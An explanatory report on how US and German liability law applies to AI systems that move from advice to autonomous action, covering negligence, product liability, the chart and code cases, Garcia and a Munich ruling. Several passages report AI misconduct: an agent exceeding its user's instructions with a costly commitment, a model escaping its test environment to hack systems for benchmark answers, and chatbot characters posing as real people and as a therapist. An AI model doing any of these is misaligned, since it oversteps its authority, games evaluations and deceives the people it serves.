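# How liability should change as AI systems move from producing text to taking actions

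## What liability is, and how an AI that acts differs from one that answers

Liability is legal responsibility for harm, which usually means paying money to the person who suffered it. Much of it comes from tort law, the body of rules for remedying harm caused by torts. A tort is an act or omission that causes harm the law recognises, to a person or to property. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, gives the example of a surgeon who amputates a patient's right leg instead of the left. The patient can sue the surgeon for money, called damages. In the United States, most tort law is state law, and judges developed much of it case by case.

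Liability rules were developed for people and the things they make, and now also have to cover AI systems. When a program produces text, a person decides what to do with it. Companies now also sell programs that take actions themselves, such as placing an order, moving a valve or running code.

### Who sues whom, and for what

The standard tort is negligence. Suppose a nurse sets an infusion pump, a device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein, to ten times the correct rate. To win damages from the nurse or the hospital, the patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the patient suffered an injury, and that the breach caused the injury.

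Doctors generally owe their patients the standard of care that prevails in the medical community. Most other people and companies owe reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. So a patient who has never heard of the firm behind a hospital's software may still have a claim against that firm. The injury normally has to be bodily harm or property damage, since courts are less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial loss. Causation means that the injury would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually depends on whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated that sort of injury.

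Tort law mainly aims to compensate injured people and deter harm. The Congressional Research Service adds punishment, which matters mostly when conduct was egregious. Who pays matters more for deterrence than for compensation. A patient whose injury costs $500,000 needs that amount, and it makes little difference to the patient who pays it. But the threat of damages prevents harm only if it falls on someone who could have done something about it. The legal scholar Herbosch (2025) writes in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that a company may forgo further safety work if it expects claims to cost less than the precautions. Few of those claims need to reach a verdict, because the parties settle the great majority of viable ones first.

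Four regimes determine who pays and what the victim has to show:

- Negligence makes a party pay for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care.
- Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm that a defective product caused.
- Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed, as an employer pays when an employee crashes the company van on a delivery.
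- Strict liability makes a party pay for harm that it caused, whether or not it took reasonable care.

Negligence is the default form of liability. The boundaries between the other forms are unclear. The Congressional Research Service classifies product liability as strict liability, while van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies from state to state.

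The possible defendants in an AI case are the developer, the deployer and the user. The developer trains the model or builds a product on it. The deployer is the hospital or plant that puts the system into use, and the user is the nurse or control-room operator who works with it. A third party is someone harmed who neither bought nor used the system, such as the patient on the pump or a family living beside the plant. Some scholars have proposed giving AI systems legal personhood, but for now they are not legal persons and have no assets, so any damages have to come from people and organisations.

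### The pump and the valve

This report follows these parties through two examples, the infusion pump and a valve in a chemical plant. A wrong valve setting can spoil a batch or, in a worse case, release something toxic. In each example, an AI model can have one of three degrees of autonomy.

| Degree | Hospital pump | Plant valve | Human decision before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | The model gives a nurse an infusion rate | The model explains a valve setting | A person decides what to do and does it |
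| Proposing | The model drafts the order for signature | The model proposes a setting to an operator | A person approves or rejects this particular change |
| Acting | The model changes the pump | The model opens the valve | None for this particular change |

When a model only informs, it produces text, images or advice (informational output) that affect the world only if a person reads them and acts on them. When it acts, it carries out steps itself through software or a machine, without a person approving them (agentic actions).

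The important distinction is between proposing an action and taking it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) makes the same distinction in its five-level scale for clinical AI: informational support, advisory support, human-confirmed execution, bounded delegated action, and adaptive autonomous management. Up to the third level, someone must authorise each specific step before anything happens to a patient. From the fourth level on, the system can act without that authorisation. Liu and Liu apply the scale to a particular task and action within a particular workflow, which is sensible because one product might only suggest insulin doses but adjust a blood-pressure drug by itself. Their levels do not match the table exactly. On their scale, an operator who reads a proposed setting off a screen and types it in is getting advisory support, while a drafted order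 that needs only a signature counts as human-confirmed execution. For liability, though, the two cases are alike in that a person approved the specific change.

The valve example describes a system in daily use. At Yokkaichi in Japan, ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation tower. Operators used to adjust two of the tower's valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because conventional automatic control could not keep the liquid level steady while also recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a model on a simulation of the tower. For six months the model only proposed settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted, before the engineers let it control the valves directly.

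According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the model ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. It has been in routine use for more than four years, and steam consumption in its first full year was about 40% lower than under manual control. Yokogawa sponsored that coverage, and the figures come from the companies and cover only one tower. The installation is also cautious. Fixed limits constrain the model, the older alarms and automatic shut-offs still work, and operators can switch the model off.

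Other plants use AI only to make recommendations. At Evonik's Marl and Antwerp sites, it recommends efficient operating points and the operator makes the final decision. Honeywell (2026) is going further with Experion Cognition, a control platform that makes both recommendations and automated decisions, which it demonstrated live at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi.

The pump is further from ordinary practice, although closed-loop controllers, which measure a patient's condition and adjust a drug in response, do exist. A 2026 systematic review, *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, covers randomised trials comparing such controllers with clinicians at adjusting vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In another randomised trial, *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*,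 a robotic system adjusted a sedative, a painkiller and a muscle relaxant during general anaesthesia. But a closed-loop controller can be a fairly simple algorithm, and these are closely monitored settings. The pumps on most wards do much less. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, which reports the views of an expert panel, describes current smart pumps as largely reactive, with little decision support beyond basic dose alerts. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that clinical agents still work under substantial human supervision. The medical profession is preparing for more autonomy, and the American Medical Association released a governance framework for agentic AI in October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reported that industry groups were writing guidance because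 federal regulation was absent.

### What changes when the system acts

The most obvious loss when an AI acts instead of answering is the human check. A nurse who reads an infusion rate on a screen can compare it with the chart and see that it is ten times the usual dose. She also has her own duty of care, and her decision comes between the model's output and its effect on the patient. Legal protection for speech is a further obstacle to claims over the model's words. When the model changes the pump directly, there is no nurse to catch the error and no intervening decision.

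When an AI proposes actions for a person to approve, the value of that check depends on whether the person actually reviews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes a pending suit in which members of a health plan allege that an algorithm let the insurer's physicians deny claims in batches, without meaningful review. A clinician signing AI-drafted pump orders at the end of a long shift could easily do the same. That risk supports the recommendation in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of the field, to place human review before high-consequence or irreversible actions. The paper also warns against a nominal sign-off at the end.

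Acting systems also take many more steps. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares asking a model to draft an email with asking an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The model produces one draft, which the user can decide whether to send. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter card details and pay, all without further input from the user. Yao also retells a newspaper report about a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. His instructions covered seeking access to the event, but at some point the agent went beyond them while he wasn't awake to notice.

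The valve shows how the risk of error grows with the number of actions. At the operators' old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, the 35-day run at Yokkaichi would have given a person 3,360 occasions to check the tower. Suppose, for illustration, that one automatic adjustment in 10,000 is dangerously wrong and that errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error in 3,360 adjustments is 1 − 0.9999^3360, or about 29%. An error rate that would be excellent for a system answering occasional questions can be unacceptable for one that acts all day, unless something else catches the errors, as the limits and shut-offs at Yokkaichi are meant to do.

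Bad advice can also hurt third parties, such as the patient on the pump, who never sees what the model told the nurse. But advice reaches the patient only through a professional who owes the patient care and whom the patient can sue, whereas a system that acts affects the patient directly. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a patient whom a hospital exposes to AI without the patient's knowledge. The driver can read the warnings or travel another way. The patient can do neither, nor can the family beside the chemical plant, so warnings and contract terms that might protect a buyer do very little for them.

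It can also be harder to find out what went wrong when an AI acts. If a nurse followed bad advice, investigators can read the advice and ask her why she believed it. If a model changed the pump itself, the cause may be a faulty sensor, the model's training, limits that the hospital set too wide, or a combination of these, and several companies may have supplied the parts. Even a careful reconstruction may not settle the central legal question, because, as Herbosch notes, it can be unclear whether harm came from substandard development or from the residual error rate of a good system. Experts watching the AI work may also have trouble telling a good unfamiliar move from a bad one. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a manager at Yokkaichi recalls that operators phoned during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had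 not thought of. The moves turned out to be fine.

This difficulty is partly avoidable, because software can record every reading and every step, while no one can record a nurse's reasoning that fully. Yao would make the log of the interaction the main evidence in court. But whether a useful log exists depends largely on the developer and the deployer, who are also the likely defendants.

Scholars disagree about how much of this calls for new law. Yao argues that agents strain the traditional tests because neither the user nor the developer may be able to foresee the particular way an agent causes harm. Herbosch replies that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, and that existing doctrines need adjustment rather than replacement. A California statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomy as a standalone defence.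 A California hospital therefore cannot escape a claim merely by showing that the pump's software acted on its own. But the patient still has to prove the rest of the case, and the statute does not divide liability between the hospital and the developer. Courts have provided little guidance so far. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service found that suits over health-related AI were generally at an early stage, without findings on the merits.

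The remaining practical question is which combination of negligence, product liability, vicarious liability and strict liability would give a developer the best reasons to make a model safe before it changes the pump or opens the valve and someone is hurt.

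## Why harmful information seldom leads to liability

If a nurse follows a model's advice and runs an infusion pump at ten times the correct rate, the patient can sue her and the hospital. Suing the developer is much harder, because the developer supplied only words, and US courts have for decades rejected most claims over wrong or dangerous information. A judge may find that the publisher owed its readers no duty of care, that the ideas in a text are not a product, or that damages would restrict speech that the First Amendment protects. If the words appeared online, a federal statute, Section 230, may also block the claim.

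### The mushroom encyclopedia

The best-known case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided under California law. In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts went foraging and relied on descriptions in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher, for product liability, breach of warranty, negligence and misrepresentation. Putnam had neither written nor edited the book, but had bought copies from a British publisher and distributed them in the United States. The trial court ruled for Putnam without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit agreed.

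On product liability, the judges separated a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. They noted that the standard summary of tort law that California courts consult listed only physical objects as products, such as tires and insecticides. They saw some appeal in applying strict liability to ideas to spread the cost of injuries, but feared that authors facing liability without fault would stop writing about how to cut trees or keep bees. Strict liability can also discourage new physical products, but the judges found that loss easier to accept than the loss of new ideas.

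The foragers proposed a narrower rule, which would cover only books that teach an inherently dangerous physical activity. The court doubted that anyone could draw that line, since ideas of all kinds are closely tied to proposed action. The foragers made a stronger argument when they compared the encyclopedia to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. The court replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the encyclopedia was more like a book on how to use a compass. That distinction seems weak for a field guide, which people use by comparing what they see with a description.

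The negligence claim failed because the court found that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of its books. It cited earlier decisions in favour of the publishers of a nursing textbook, whose constipation remedy had injured a student, and of a metalworking book, whose readers were hurt in an explosion. The foragers then argued that Putnam should at least have printed a warning. But to know what to warn about, Putnam would have had to check the contents, which the court had just said it had no duty to do. The Ninth Circuit followed its own *Winter* decision in *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*, a suit over car repair manuals by a reader who had lost only money.

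*Winter* left open whether the authors owed their readers a duty of care, because Putnam had not written the text. A publisher can also take on a duty voluntarily. The court cited an earlier case in which the magazine *Good Housekeeping* was liable for a defective product because it had examined the product and given it its seal. The court added that a claim of libel or deliberate misrepresentation would have been stronger.

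The developer of a dosing model is not much like Putnam, because it trained the system that composes the text. If the developer also tells the hospital that it has validated the infusion rates, it starts to resemble *Good Housekeeping*.

### Free speech as a limit on tort

In *Winter* the First Amendment was only a reason not to create a new duty, but it can also defeat a claim directly. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), an article for the free-speech organisation FIRE, traces this to the Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained factual errors. Alabama argued that the Constitution had no bearing on a civil suit between private parties. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a state exercises its power when its courts award damages for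 speech. It also worried that people who fear ruinous damages will keep quiet even about things that are true.

Courts have since rejected several claims that blamed entertainment for a suicide, including suits over the game Dungeons & Dragons and an Ozzy Osbourne song. In a recent case, a family sued Netflix after a girl watched *13 Reasons Why*, a series about a teenager's suicide, and then took her own life. The family tried to avoid the speech problem by objecting to the lack of a warning and to the recommendation algorithm, which they said had targeted vulnerable children. The court said that without the content there would be no claim. Plaintiffs suing over chatbots often argue along similar lines, so they have to explain why their case is different.

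Tone argues that liability would silence AI developers even more than it would silence newspapers, because a developer, unlike an editor, cannot read every sentence before it reaches the public. A developer afraid of lawsuits might therefore block whole subjects, such as tooth decay or cleaning chemicals, and users would lose some of the most useful answers. This is a prediction, and how much a developer would have to block depends on how precisely it can correct a model. A product built only to calculate infusion rates also covers few other subjects that could be blocked.

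### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts deadly advice about mushrooms on a forum, an injured reader generally cannot sue the forum as the post's publisher, though the user who wrote it may still be liable.

The protection depends on the information coming from someone else. In *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that the protection should not cover a chatbot, because the program composes its answers instead of quoting existing pages. The statute also counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information as a provider of it. A developer might object that a model derives its sentences from other people's writing in its training data. Volokh answers that human authors also work with existing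 words. His reading does not bind courts, but it fits the text of the statute well.

It is also awkward for developers, because if a chatbot's answer is the developer's own information, the developer is less like Putnam, which distributed a finished book, and more like the book's authors, whose duties the court in *Winter* did not decide.

### When words do lead to liability

Legal protection for speech has limits, and AI companies are most likely to run into the limit on defamation. A statement is defamatory if it makes a false factual claim about someone to at least one other person and damages the subject's reputation. An AI search summary could defame a job applicant even if only one employer saw it. Volokh argues that courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand the words, and that companies advertise how accurate their models are. This is his reply to the objection that nobody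 should take a model's output as fact because it merely predicts words. A general warning that answers may contain errors does not protect the company, just as a newspaper cannot accuse a man of a crime and escape liability by adding that it may be mistaken. The chatbot's terms of use don't help either, because the person it defames never agreed to them.

The claimant must also prove fault. Public officials and public figures have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, which is difficult when a model invented the statement and no employee has seen it. Volokh thinks they could succeed if they alerted the company to the falsehood, it took no reasonable steps to prevent it, and the model repeated it. Private individuals can sometimes win by proving negligence, for example by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented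 the error.

Fraud requires a deliberate falsehood, so a model's ordinary mistakes seldom qualify. Notice to the company might again change the outcome. *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a hypothetical program that keeps attributing an invented quotation to a reputable medical source. If the law imposes liability for knowingly false statements that lead to injury, which the post treats as unsettled, a company might be liable once it learned of the quotation and refused to block it. Under that approach, a hospital's report of a dangerous infusion rate would help later patients to sue, but not the first one.

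A chatbot's wrong answer is rarely incitement, which is speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. But courts have let claims proceed over a magazine's "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a murder and over a detailed manual for hit men. Tone notes that free-speech advocates dispute these rulings, and argues that the developer of a general-purpose model has much less reason to foresee a particular crime than someone who publishes a guide to committing it. Repeated warnings about the model's behaviour could strengthen the case that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

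Professional advice is closer to the hospital example. A psychiatrist who tells a patient to do something harmful is only speaking, but may have to pay damages because psychiatrists owe their patients a duty of care. Negligent misrepresentation extends a similar idea to some people who supply information for others to rely on. *Expanding Publisher Liability* (1989) lists decisions that held surveyors and people who summarise land ownership records liable to third parties who foreseeably relied on their work.

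A surveyor knows roughly who will use the survey and what for, whereas the publisher of a mushroom guide sells to anyone. A developer that sells a hospital a model for calculating infusion rates is more like the surveyor, because it knows that a nurse will use the number on a patient. A judge might not accept that comparison, especially since many of the older cases concerned money rather than bodily injury.

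### What the court decided in Garcia

Lawsuits over chatbots have raised these old questions again. In August 2026 Tone cited a tracker that counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one, a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for his pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. In another, a father alleges that Google's Gemini coached his son through violent "missions" that ended in the son's suicide.

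*Garcia v. Character Technologies* moved past the complaint stage. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out the allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for conversing with AI characters, in April 2023. Some characters insisted that they were real people, and one that he used presented itself as a licensed therapist. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, came to feel he was in love with one of them, and withdrew from his ordinary life. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with that character.

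His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously developed language models. The defendants' main arguments were that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app was not a product. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes and criticises her main rulings:

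- **Speech:** The defendants could invoke their users' right to receive speech, but Conway was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the model's output was speech.
- **Product:** The app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, and not from the ideas or expressions in it.
- **Duty:** By releasing the app to the public, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.
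- **Google:** Garcia could proceed on the theory that Google had made a component of the app, and that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies.

Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it had caused Sewell's death. Her ruling on speech was provisional, so the defendants could have raised the point again once both sides had gathered evidence.

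JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported in January that the court had dismissed *Garcia* after the parties agreed to settle, with 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked* that the companies had also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits. *Garcia* therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts are free to reject. It may still influence how developers design chatbots, since they now know that a similar claim can survive the first attempt to dismiss it.

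### Speech, relationship or design

Conway's hesitation to treat chatbot output as speech drew quick criticism. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the think tank AEI, argued that the ruling was mistaken. Goldman thought it was plainly wrong to doubt that strings of words are speech, and that the real question was who was speaking. The defendants had avoided that question by relying on the rights of listeners. Goldman was also uncomfortable with celebrating the right to receive material when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and had used it for self-harm.

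Volokh argues more fully for First Amendment protection, noting that developers choose training data and adjust a model's answers much as a publisher sets the direction of a newspaper. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in *Garcia*, likewise treats developers' training choices as expressive. Volokh acknowledges the counterargument that developers want a model able to say almost anything, in which case its answers are hardly their own message. He relies more on the rights of users. The First Amendment protects people's right to read foreign propaganda and the works of dead authors, so the lack of a human speaker should not let a state suppress AI-written criticism of the government. People also use AI to draft what they want to say themselves.

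The argument that AI output is speech is convincing against censorship, but it does not settle who pays for an injury. A doctor's advice is speech too, and patients can sue over it. To defeat a claim by a patient harmed by a wrong infusion rate, a developer must also argue that it owed the patient no duty, which depends on more than whether the output was speech.

In a passage that Tone quotes, the law professor Jane Bambauer explains that courts tend to treat generally available speech as "buyer beware" unless the speaker gives some sort of warranty. Whether the speaker owes the listener a duty would then depend on their relationship. Tone concludes that a chatbot's general information should be treated like a book or a stranger's advice, and cites *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), in which a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. The Pennsylvania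 Supreme Court found no liability because it presumed that an adult in full possession of his faculties could reject what he heard.

The comparison works reasonably well for an adult who asks a chatbot about a leaky roof, but badly for a 14-year-old who spends months talking to a character that claims to be a therapist, or for a nurse whose hospital bought the system to calculate doses. A court can distinguish these cases by considering the relationship, but not by issuing a single ruling that all output is or is not speech.

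Garcia's lawyers took another route. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) described the core issue as whether the language model was a defective product that caused foreseeable harm to young people. Supporters of this view can point to decisions that a company makes before any conversation starts and that don't depend on what the characters say, such as whether to check a user's age.

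Goldman rejects the distinction, arguing that design is part of a developer's expression and that nobody can describe such an app's defects without discussing its content. Goldman also faults Conway for not addressing *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an Illinois court rejected claims that the gaming platform Roblox was addictive, partly on First Amendment grounds. The objection is strongest on causation. A missing age check may be a defect unrelated to words, but Sewell's alleged injury still came through conversations, just as the alleged harm in the Netflix case came through a television series. The design argument is therefore better at showing what a company could have done differently than at avoiding the First Amendment altogether.

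The disagreement narrows when an AI system takes actions as well as producing text. Tone gives the example of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into other companies' systems to find the answers to a benchmark. Tone accepts that ordinary tort law can deal with such actions, and that free-speech protection may weaken when a claim targets what a system does. But the same model may both answer questions and act, so courts would have to separate its answers from its actions.

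### Google's AI summaries in Germany

A German court has been less willing to protect AI-generated text, at least where a company's reputation is at stake. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), dated 28 May and made public in June, concerned the AI summaries that Google displays with its search results. Two related Munich publishers complained about the summary shown when someone searched for their online shop's name together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The summary opened with "Yes" and linked the publishers to subscription traps and to unconnected firms. The article it cited did not mention the publishers.

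Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. Under earlier German rulings, an ordinary search engine operator has to act only after being notified of an obvious violation. The court held that these summaries were different because they had their own wording, structure and conclusions and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It treated them as Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that host other people's material.

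The judges also noted that if Google were not responsible, the publishers could not have sued the linked websites instead, since none of them had made the false statement. The same problem arises with chatbots more widely, because a chatbot's answer has no separate author. The foragers in *Winter* could at least identify their book's authors, even if suing them might not have succeeded.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that someone who makes a statement is not generally relieved of liability because readers could disprove it through further research. It compared users of the summaries to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, and said the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

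Much of this matches Volokh's view of US law, including that AI output is not merely third-party content and that doubts about its reliability do not excuse defamation. Volokh and the court disagree more about the value of the speech. Munich Regional Court I accepted that Google could invoke freedom of expression, but gave it less weight because the opinions came from an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction and mainly served Google's business. Volokh would protect the same text as if a human had written it, unless an established exception applied. Defamation is such an exception, so the publishers might also have had a claim in the United States, but they would have had to prove fault to recover damages.

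The German order bars Google from repeating most of the disputed statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, but awards no damages. The order is not final, and Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The case involved no physical injury, so a German reader poisoned by an AI summary about mushrooms would need to bring a different claim.

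## When words are treated as a product or as conduct

An AI system that changes an infusion pump's settings does so by sending text. The command may be one line that sets the rate to 50 millilitres an hour, and a nurse could read the same line on a screen. If free-speech law protected all text alike, it would protect an agent's actions too. Even scholars who favour strong protection don't go that far. Peter Henderson, Volokh and another colleague have argued that the First Amendment probably covers most AI output. But when Henderson explained in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that developers would be hard to sue, he assumed that their models took no autonomous actions in the world.

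*Functional Speech* (Healy, 2020) discusses its title term, which refers to words addressed to a machine with no human intermediary. The term fits a direct command to a pump, but it doesn't settle how to treat a drafted order that a nurse approves first. US courts have faced comparable problems with flight charts, trading software and a program for unlocking DVDs. Their rulings, together with the law on causation and on speech used to commit a wrong, suggest four tests.

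### Flight charts as products

The main US authority for treating information as a product comes from lawsuits over several plane crashes that happened while the pilots were using charts from Jeppesen, a commercial publisher. These instrument approach charts help pilots land when they cannot see the ground. Jeppesen drew them from data that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplied as tables and text.

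In November 1964 a Bonanza Airlines plane flew into high ground near Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The insurer that had settled with the passengers' families sued the chart maker Jeppesen to recover its money. It objected to how the chart was drawn but did not dispute the figures on it. The scales of the side and overhead views differed by a factor of five, although they roughly matched on most of the airline's other charts. In *Aetna Casualty and Surety Company v. Jeppesen Company* (1978), the trial judge found the chart defective and the main cause of the crash. The Ninth Circuit later reversed the judgment for the insurer, according to the copy of the appeal on Leagle, but courts still cite that appeal for the rule that charts are products.

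In the Second Circuit case *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co* (1983), a chart wrongly marked the airport at Martinsburg, West Virginia, as "ILS", meaning that it had a full instrument landing system, with one radio beam to guide a plane's direction and another to guide its descent. The airport had only the first beam. An experienced airline pilot, flying his own plane with his father and six-year-old son, asked for an ILS landing and hit a ridge in line with the runway. The jury awarded the two estates that sued about $1.5 million.

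*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) arose from a cargo flight that hit a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, killing six people. *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*, a later dispute over whether the government should reimburse Jeppesen, the chart's publisher, describes two omissions. The FAA's landing procedure set no minimum altitude for the stretch leading into it, because a supervisor had deleted one from the draft. Jeppesen's chart also omitted a warning, printed in a separate government booklet, that a navigation signal was unusable at low altitude. The jury awarded $11.63 million against Jeppesen and found no negligence by the crew.

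Jeppesen argued in *Saloomey* that it was providing a service. The judges held that it mass-produced and marketed its charts, so it had to bear the cost of accidents caused by defects in them. They distinguished the charts from architects' plans and other data supplied under individually tailored arrangements. In *Brocklesby*, Jeppesen argued that it had only republished a government regulation. According to *Spatial Products* (2008), a blog summary of the case, the court answered that Jeppesen had converted the text into graphic form, had represented that the chart contained all the necessary information, and had its own procedures for catching errors.

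Federal law now softens that result. eCFR's *§ 15.101 Applicability* introduces a procedure for the government to indemnify a publisher that accurately depicts a defective FAA procedure. The chart is still a product, but the agency that made the mistake pays. Similarly, a developer and a hospital could agree by contract that the hospital will cover liability caused by errors in its own drug database.

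The California Court of Appeal's *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985) gives the fullest explanation of why a sheet of paper can be a product. A jet hit a hill near an airport in upstate New York. Jeppesen's chart omitted that hill and showed a lower one nearby, although the company's manual required staff to choose the highest points. The trial judge thought strict liability applied only to things that are physically dangerous in themselves, such as explosives. The appeal court disagreed and looked instead to the purposes of product liability to decide what counts as a product. Those purposes include protecting people who cannot protect themselves.

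In *Winter*, the mushroom case, the Ninth Circuit compared a chart to a compass, which can hurt people by leading them over a cliff. It suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be similar. The remark was an aside in a case about a book, so it is not binding, but it fits a dosing model well because the model converts data into a number that a nurse needs immediately and the patient cannot check.

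A developer might invoke the exception for tailored data, since the model calculates each rate for one patient. That argument seems weak when thousands of hospitals run the same model, because the developer mass-produces the model itself. A model that explains in general terms what a plant valve does is closer to the mushroom book. General-purpose models are harder to classify, because it is often unclear what result the developer designed them to produce.

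### What code expresses and what it does

The chart cases help a patient bring a product liability claim, but the developer may still raise the First Amendment as a defence. The most useful ruling on that question is *Universal v. Corley* (2001), which concerned DeCSS, a program that removes copy protection from DVDs. A court had ordered the defendants not to post DeCSS on their website. They argued that code deserves the same protection as a blueprint or a recipe.

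The appeals court agreed that code can be speech, because a programmer can read it and learn from it. But code can make a computer do something at once, whereas a recipe produces nothing until a cook understands it and decides to follow it. The court therefore split DeCSS into an expressive part and a functional part. The order targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, which the court did not regard as speech, so the government needed less justification than it would for suppressing ideas. The judges compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan printed on it, which a state may restrict because the key opens jail cells, regardless of the slogan. The trial judge had written, in a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Code As Speech*, that code is no more purely expressive than an assassination is purely a political statement.

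An agent's command to a pump fits this analysis easily. An engineer can read the command in a log, but the patient is suing over what it made the pump do. However, *Corley* concerned a court order under a copyright statute, and it only weakens a constitutional defence. The patient still needs a claim against the developer in negligence or product liability.

The defendants in *Corley* also pointed out that nothing happens until a person runs the program. The court replied that this could take as little as one click of a mouse, and held that this "momentary intercession of human action" did not make the code entirely speech. This is probably the closest that US courts have come to ruling on nominal human approval. The comparison with a drafted pump order is imperfect, because someone who launches DeCSS is only starting a program, while a nurse who signs an order is supposed to be judging its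 contents.

Text written for people can also lose protection as speech if the seller tells them to act on it without thinking. *Corley* explains an earlier decision, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), about Recurrence, a program that gave customers signals to buy and sell currency futures. According to Stavin, in *CFTC v. Vartuli*, the sellers first marketed the system as a book. They told customers to follow the signals "with no second-guessing", and the court held that signals sold for mechanical use were not protected speech, even though they consisted of words. The sellers therefore had to register with the regulator as trading advisers. The court accepted that the same signals might be speech for a customer who treated them as advice. It faulted the trial court's injunction for banning the distribution of Recurrence as speech without the scrutiny that such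 bans require.

A year earlier, in *Taucher v. Born* (1999), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had ruled for publishers of trading books, newsletters, websites and software who objected to the same registration requirement. The products in the two cases overlapped, so the instruction to obey may have mattered more in *Vartuli* than the format. On that reasoning, a developer that tells nurses to enter whatever infusion rate appears on the screen could lose protection even though its model only provides information. A developer that sells the same model as a second opinion would have a better defence.

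### Words that are part of a wrongful act

The First Amendment also does not protect speech that is integral to unlawful conduct. Tone contrasts a stranger who explains in general how people commit a crime with one who hears about a plan to rob a particular bank, coaches the robber and suggests where to hide the money. Cases between these two are difficult. *Corley* cites rulings that denied protection to instructions for violating tax law and for building an explosive device, and another that protected a magazine's instructions for a dangerous sex act. The Volokh Conspiracy describes liability for accurate information that helps criminals as an unresolved question. According to its post, a company might be liable for knowingly distributing such information, but probably not for doing so negligently.

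This test works best for deliberate harm. If an operator tells a model that he wants to gas a colleague and the model explains which valve to open and which alarm to disable, the explanation is part of the attack. For an honest error, the test has to rely on the rest of tort law. Nobody planned the tenfold dose, so the order is wrongful only if another rule, such as negligence, makes it so.

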